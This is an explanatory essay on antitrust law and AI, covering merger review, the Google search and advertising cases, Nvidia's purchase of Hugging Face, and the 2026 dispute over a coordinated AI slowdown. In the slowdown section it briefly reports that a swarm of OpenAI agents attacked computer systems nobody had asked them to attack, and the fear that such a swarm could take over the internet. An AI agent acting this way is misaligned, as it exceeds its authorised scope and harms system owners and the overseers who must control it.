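Competition law, which Americans call antitrust law, restricts how a company wins or keeps its power. A company that became a monopoly by making a better product is allowed to remain one. A dominant AI supplier might break competition law if it demanded large minimum payments so that customers could not afford to try a rival, but it would break no US law just by charging a high price for the best model.

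### What courts and regulators can do

Authorities can try to block a merger, ban conduct that shuts out competitors, or obtain an order giving those competitors access to something they need. In the United States, the Clayton Act of 1914 covers mergers that may substantially reduce competition. Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and section 2 forbids companies from gaining or keeping a monopoly by excluding rivals. A judge who finds a violation can order the company to change its contracts, share data or sell part of its business. The European Union has similar rules. Under its Digital Markets Act, the European Commission can also make the largest platforms open up to competitors without first proving that they abused their position.

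Competition law leaves the choice of products to companies. A judge could stop a cloud company from shutting out a start-up that makes software to detect crop disease, but could not order anyone to build that software.

Cases also take years. The Justice Department sued Google over internet search in October 2020, and in August 2024 Judge Amit Mehta ruled that Google had illegally kept its monopoly. In the meantime, OpenAI had released ChatGPT. Sometimes the market changes so much that the case fails. The FTC sued Meta in 2020 over its purchases of Instagram and WhatsApp and lost in November 2025, because the judge found that Meta by then competed with TikTok and YouTube. Authorities can act sooner with temporary orders. In December 2025 Italy's competition authority told Meta to suspend its ban on rival chatbots in WhatsApp while it investigated.

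Merger reviews are faster, but many deals are never reviewed. *Google's hidden empire* (Blankertz, Rock and Shaxson, 2025) counts more than 250 acquisitions by Google, of which the European Commission has reviewed four since 2004. It never reviewed the 2014 purchase of DeepMind, the British company that later developed Gemini. One reason is that the EU normally reviews a deal only if at least two of the companies involved each have EU sales above €250 million, and a young AI laboratory may have brilliant researchers but almost no sales.

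Authorities can also review a deal and misjudge it. In 2008 the Commission approved Google's purchase of DoubleClick, an advertising technology company, after concluding that Google could not shut out competitors in online advertising. In April 2025 a US judge found that Google had illegally monopolised parts of that business. Blankertz and her colleagues blame a style of economics that makes harm from vertical mergers very hard to prove. The outcome fits their criticism, although nobody can know how online advertising would have developed if the Commission had blocked the deal.

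The suppliers with the least competition are the hardest to restrain with US competition law. The HHI, a measure of market concentration, is highest for ASML's machines and TSMC's chip packaging, and a US court could not realistically break up a Dutch or a Taiwanese company. Splitting ASML also would not produce a second company that knew how to make its machines.

### Partnerships that are not quite mergers

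The FTC can demand documents for a study without accusing anyone of breaking the law. In January 2024 it ordered Microsoft, Amazon, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to supply information about their partnerships. The staff report of January 2025 described the contracts and identified three risks. The partnerships could leave other developers short of compute and engineers, make it more expensive for OpenAI or Anthropic to change cloud provider, and give cloud companies confidential information about developers they also compete with.

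The report made useful facts public, but as a study it could not change any contracts. OpenAI later negotiated looser ties to Microsoft without a court order.

British regulators asked whether such partnerships counted as mergers. In 2024 they decided they could not investigate Amazon's investment in Anthropic, partly because Anthropic's British turnover was no more than £70 million. In March 2025, after more than a year of work, they concluded that Microsoft had not taken control of OpenAI, so they could not review that partnership as a merger.

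A company can also obtain a competitor's technology and staff without buying it. Nvidia paid $20 billion to license the technology of Groq, a chip designer, and hired its top executives. The Justice Department was reportedly examining whether Nvidia had arranged the deal this way to avoid a merger review (Stan, 2026, *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports*).

### Nvidia and Hugging Face

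Hugging Face runs a website where developers share open-weight models and data. Nvidia agreed to buy it in September 2026 for $12.9 billion and expects to complete the purchase in the first half of 2027. Reuters, citing two unnamed sources, reported that the Justice Department is asking whether the deal would give Nvidia control of a "fundamental distribution point for AI" that it could use against rivals. The department has been investigating Nvidia's deals and sales practices more widely since the Biden administration.

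Economists have a standard reason to doubt that such a merger does harm. Suppose Nvidia is the only seller of AI chips, and a customer will pay $100 for a chip together with a library of models to run on it. Independent libraries compete and charge their cost, $10, so Nvidia can charge $90 for the chip. If Nvidia bought a library and shut out the others, it could charge $100 for the package, but it would have to pay the $10 cost and would still earn $90, so it would gain nothing.

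The argument fails if the library helps customers switch to another chip. Suppose AMD sells a chip for $70 that works just as well if the library supports it. Nvidia then has to cut its price to about $70. If Nvidia owned the library, it could make AMD's chips awkward to use and go back to charging $90. The Justice Department therefore needs to know how much Hugging Face helps developers move away from Nvidia's chips and from CUDA, Nvidia's software for them.

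Nvidia has promised to keep supporting other companies' chips and clouds. Developers could also copy many of the models on Hugging Face to another site, and anyone is free to modify much of Hugging Face's own software. That limits what Nvidia could do with the site, though a replacement would have to persuade a very large number of developers to move at about the same time.

European authorities may not be able to review Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face. Bologa (2026), in *AI Antitrust*, puts Hugging Face's annual revenue at $150 million, far below the EU threshold for merger review. Nvidia is paying about 86 times that amount, which shows how badly revenue can understate a company's importance. Ten civil society organisations have asked European authorities to investigate anyway. They fear that Europe could stop depending on a few companies' models but come to depend on Nvidia's chips instead.

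A court ruling due on 16 December 2026 may decide how much the Commission can do about such deals. In 2024 Nvidia agreed to buy Run:ai, an Israeli company whose software shares work among AI chips. Run:ai's sales were too low for an ordinary EU review, but Italy's authority had the power to call in smaller deals and referred this one to the Commission. The Commission approved it without conditions, but Nvidia challenged the Commission's right to review it. If Nvidia wins, the EU will find it harder to review purchases of young AI companies. If it loses, Italy or another country with similar powers could try to refer the Hugging Face deal.

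### What the Google cases changed

Mehta's September 2025 decision on search remedies also covered AI, because the Justice Department had argued that Google could use the same tactics to dominate chatbots. Mehta barred exclusive contracts for distributing Google's search engine, browser and Gemini app. That should prevent contracts like the one that reportedly stopped Motorola from making Perplexity its default assistant. Google must also share part of its search index and some user data with qualified competitors, which can include AI companies. An OpenAI executive had testified that the company asked Google for access to its search results and Google refused.

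The Justice Department asked Mehta to make Google sell its Chrome browser, and he declined. It also proposed that Google sell its stakes in AI companies, including Anthropic, but dropped the idea in March 2025 because of possible unintended consequences. Mehta said he was cautious partly because well-funded AI companies were already challenging Google in a way that no search engine had for years.

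Google may still pay Apple and others to make its products the default, as long as the contracts are not exclusive. State governments told the appeals court that this leaves Google "free to buy tomorrow's defaults" with the proceeds of illegal conduct, according to Law360's *States Ask DC Circ. To Ban Google From Paying To Be Default*. If Allcott and colleagues are right that habit protects Google's market share more than its data does, the dispute over default payments matters more than the one over data sharing.

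Google wants the appeals court to throw out the whole verdict, arguing that "competition on the merits never violates the antitrust laws", according to MediaPost's *Google Pushes Court To Scuttle Search Monopoly Verdict* (2026). Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal* reports that both sides asked the court to hear the appeal as soon as 9 December 2026. They are still arguing in the lower court about what the remedies require. The outcome remains uncertain six years after the Justice Department sued.

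In the separate advertising case, Judge Leonie Brinkema ordered Google to open up its technology for placing adverts but refused to break up the business. Vaheesan (2026), in *The Google Remedies Turn Landmark Verdicts Into a Whimper*, complains that two judges have now found that Google broke the law but have let it keep its main competitive advantages. Vaheesan works at the Open Markets Institute, which supported the government in both cases. The Justice Department has praised the advertising order but has not ruled out an appeal.

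The European Commission has also ordered data sharing, under the Digital Markets Act. Google appealed in September 2026, saying the order would force it to hand over people's search histories without anonymizing them enough (Schwartz, 2026, *Google Appeals European Commission's DMA Requirement To Share Search History Data*). The concern is reasonable, because a person's searches can reveal an illness or a home address even without a name attached. Removing more detail protects users but makes the data less useful to a competitor.

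### Would enforcement slow innovation?

Opponents of stricter enforcement worry that it would discourage the investment that AI companies need. Suppose a start-up costs $30 million to fund. It has a 10 percent chance of becoming an independent company worth $200 million and a 20 percent chance of selling itself to a dominant company for $75 million. An investor can expect

$$0.1 \times \$200\text{m} + 0.2 \times \$75\text{m} = \$35 \text{ million}$$

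and funds it. If the law rules out the dominant buyer and the next one would pay only $25 million, the expected return falls to $25 million and the start-up never begins.

The result depends on what the other buyers would pay. If one would pay $60 million, the expected return is $32 million and the investor still goes ahead. A dominant company may also offer the highest price because it wants to remove a competitor, in which case the investor is rewarded but the public is deprived of the invention. In *Killer Acquisitions* (2021), Colleen Cunningham, Florian Ederer and Song Ma estimated that the buyer was trying to stop a competing project in 5.3 to 7.4 percent of the drug-industry acquisitions they studied.

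Forcing dominant firms to give competitors access to their assets has some historical support. In 1956 the US government settled an antitrust case against the Bell telephone system by requiring it to license its existing patents for free. *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation* (2020), by Martin Watzinger and colleagues, found that other companies, mainly young and small ones, then produced more inventions that built on Bell's. It found no such increase in telephone equipment, where Bell could still shut competitors out. An AI company that received Google's data but could not reach Google's users might face a similar obstacle.

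The objection is therefore strongest against a general ban on large companies buying start-ups. It is much weaker against a rule that lets phone makers choose their own default assistant, because that rule takes no reward away from anyone who invents a better one. Supporters of enforcement also cite the early internet, where they think governments didn't act until a few companies controlled the main markets.

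### Why an agreement to slow down may be illegal

In 2026 several of the companies asked for less competition, arguing that competition was making AI dangerous. For example, if two developers split a $100 billion market equally and both slow down, each still earns $50 billion and benefits from a lower risk of disaster, which it values at another $10 billion. If only one slows down, it loses $20 billion of business to the other and the risk hardly changes.

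| | Rival slows down | Rival keeps going |
|---|---|---|
| Company slows down | $60 billion | $30 billion |
| Company keeps going | $70 billion | $50 billion |

Each company does better by continuing, whatever the other does, so both continue and get $50 billion each. With a binding agreement, they could each get $60 billion.

The same table can describe a cartel. Suppose the extra $10 billion came from spending less on research, because neither company had to fear a better product from the other. The companies would want the agreement just as much, but their customers would get worse products.

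US courts treat most agreements between competitors under the "rule of reason", which weighs their benefits to competition against their harm. They condemn a few kinds, including agreements to limit output, "per se", without considering any justification. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, warns that a court could put a joint pause in the per se category. Safety might not be an acceptable defence even under the rule of reason. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineers' association's claim that competitive bidding would endanger the public by lowering the quality of engineering.

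Felstead compares versions of a proposal by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, in which developers would stop work on a model that failed a test for dangerous capabilities. If each company decided for itself, there would be little legal risk, but a company could ignore the result. A formal agreement would work better but be much riskier legally, because commitments, inspections and penalties for cheating would also prove to a court that an agreement existed. A middle version, in which each company signed a separate contract with the same auditor, would be easier to defend, though one company's failed test could still hold back another company's products.

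Congress could remove most of the antitrust risk by requiring developers to stop at a specified level of danger, since obeying a law is not a conspiracy. Section 708 of the Defense Production Act already lets the government sponsor voluntary agreements between competitors and gives participants a defence against antitrust claims. Officials used it to coordinate medical supplies during the Covid-19 pandemic.

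### The slowdown dispute of 2026

On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), an essay that turned this legal question into a political one. He argued that AI was speeding up its own development, and cited a recent incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. He feared that a more capable swarm could take over the internet within 6 to 12 months.

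Amodei proposed three steps. Each leading company would give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have, which Anthropic promised to do immediately. Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of development. Governments would then try to reach agreement with authoritarian countries. He said democracies could slow down only as much as their lead over China allowed.

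The heads of rival companies agreed within nine hours (Berkowitz, 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*). Elon Musk wrote that "Dario is right", and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind called the direction correct. Sam Altman said OpenAI also wanted to pace the frontier, and he matched the promise on evaluators. David Sacks, who had advised President Trump on AI, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. He wrote that if they did not, people would know this was a bid for "regulatory capture", meaning rules that serve the companies they are supposed to control.

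Amodei had written that some safety discussions between companies would need a narrow antitrust waiver. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that AI companies approached Congress and regulators about a broad exemption for a coordinated slowdown. A waiver that let engineers compare safety tests would protect a company's profits much less than one that let managers agree on when to release new models.

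Trump rejected a slowdown within two days of CEOs calling for one, saying that whoever wins with AI wins (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*). On 15 September the FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, said that in his personal opinion everyone should be "deeply suspicious" of companies that wanted both new regulations and an antitrust exemption. He thought they were asking for barriers to protect them from newcomers (Godoy, 2026, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*).

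Altman said that OpenAI would not wait for an exemption or a new law. The next day his policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed that OpenAI had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks.

Four subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google on 18 September, alleging that the companies illegally agreed to improve their products more slowly. The plaintiffs want an injunction and triple damages. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) explains that the complaint relies on public statements and press reports, with no leaked documents, and does not claim that the safety concerns are fake. The complaint treats Amodei's essay as an offer and the other executives' replies as acceptance. It also uses his remark about needing a waiver as evidence that the companies knew the legal risk.

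The subscribers will have to show that the companies made a commitment, since praising the same essay does not amount to a contract. Lehane's statement helps the subscribers' case more than the social media posts do, but companies can work together on safety tests without agreeing to delay any product. If the argument about the waiver succeeds, companies may learn not to ask for permission in public.

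The White House offered a voluntary agreement instead of an exemption. On 29 September, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed a one-page accord calling for "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and independent oversight by company boards. Trump called it "morally binding". Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarises the terms as an instruction to companies to press ahead and police themselves. Sacks said the companies had accepted responsibility, while Amodei called the accord only "a start".

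In November the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, asked a panel of antitrust experts about cooperation on AI safety. Its *AI & Antitrust* (2026) reports that most resisted a formal antitrust exemption but saw value in official guidance. Several suggested business review letters, in which the Justice Department tells companies whether it intends to challenge a plan they have described. One warned that industries had often used safety as an excuse for standards that kept competitors out.

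Anthropic then slowed down on its own. On 30 November, Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the company had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models until it had better filters against misuse. Smaller research projects continued. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026) that the training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of 2 to 3 days, or about one day for every two and a half weeks of delay.

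The chief executives' agreement in September produced little, which suggests that a few of them cannot set the pace of AI together. They could not obtain an exemption from competition law, and the president openly wanted them to go faster. The government did not set the pace either. It left competition in place, which pushed each company to continue. The National Security Agency reportedly had more success when it asked companies to pause code-breaking research, perhaps because each company could comply without making an agreement with its rivals.

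### Protection from rivals, or a race no company can leave?

Ferguson's suspicion fits several facts. When Anthropic's chief executive proposed slowing the AI race, the company was preparing to sell shares to the public and, according to Karpf (2026) in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, was winning. A limit on progress helps the leader most, and a rich company can meet expensive safety rules more easily than a newcomer can. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the exemption request "a ruse".

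But this reading does not explain well why Musk and Altman agreed. Companies that are behind have the most to lose if everyone slows down, unless they mainly want to save money. It is also a poor explanation of Anthropic's own delay, because a company that wanted only protection from competitors had no reason to hold back while they carried on. A sceptic can reply that a delay amounting to two or three days was an easy way to impress investors and politicians. The pause on releasing new models is harder to dismiss, because Anthropic can lose sales to companies that keep releasing theirs.

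The other reading is that the companies are sincere but cannot leave the race on their own. The small effect of Anthropic's delay supports this, as does Amodei's worry about China. It does less to explain why the antitrust waiver became so important. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind were already cooperating without one, and a law that bound every developer would have made most of the waiver unnecessary. Amodei did set out principles for such a law, but only in November. The September timing also fits a more political explanation, since Berkowitz reported that the companies may have hoped to avoid a crackdown on worse terms just before the midterm elections.

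Both readings could be partly true, because someone can fear a technology and still prefer rules that favour their own company. The terms of any future exemption would help show how much each motive matters. Companies worried mainly about safety should accept an exemption that covers only named dangers, expires after a year or two, excludes prices and ordinary product releases, and lets government officials attend the meetings. If the companies instead pressed for control over release dates, or for tests that only a company of their size could afford, Ferguson's explanation would look much stronger.
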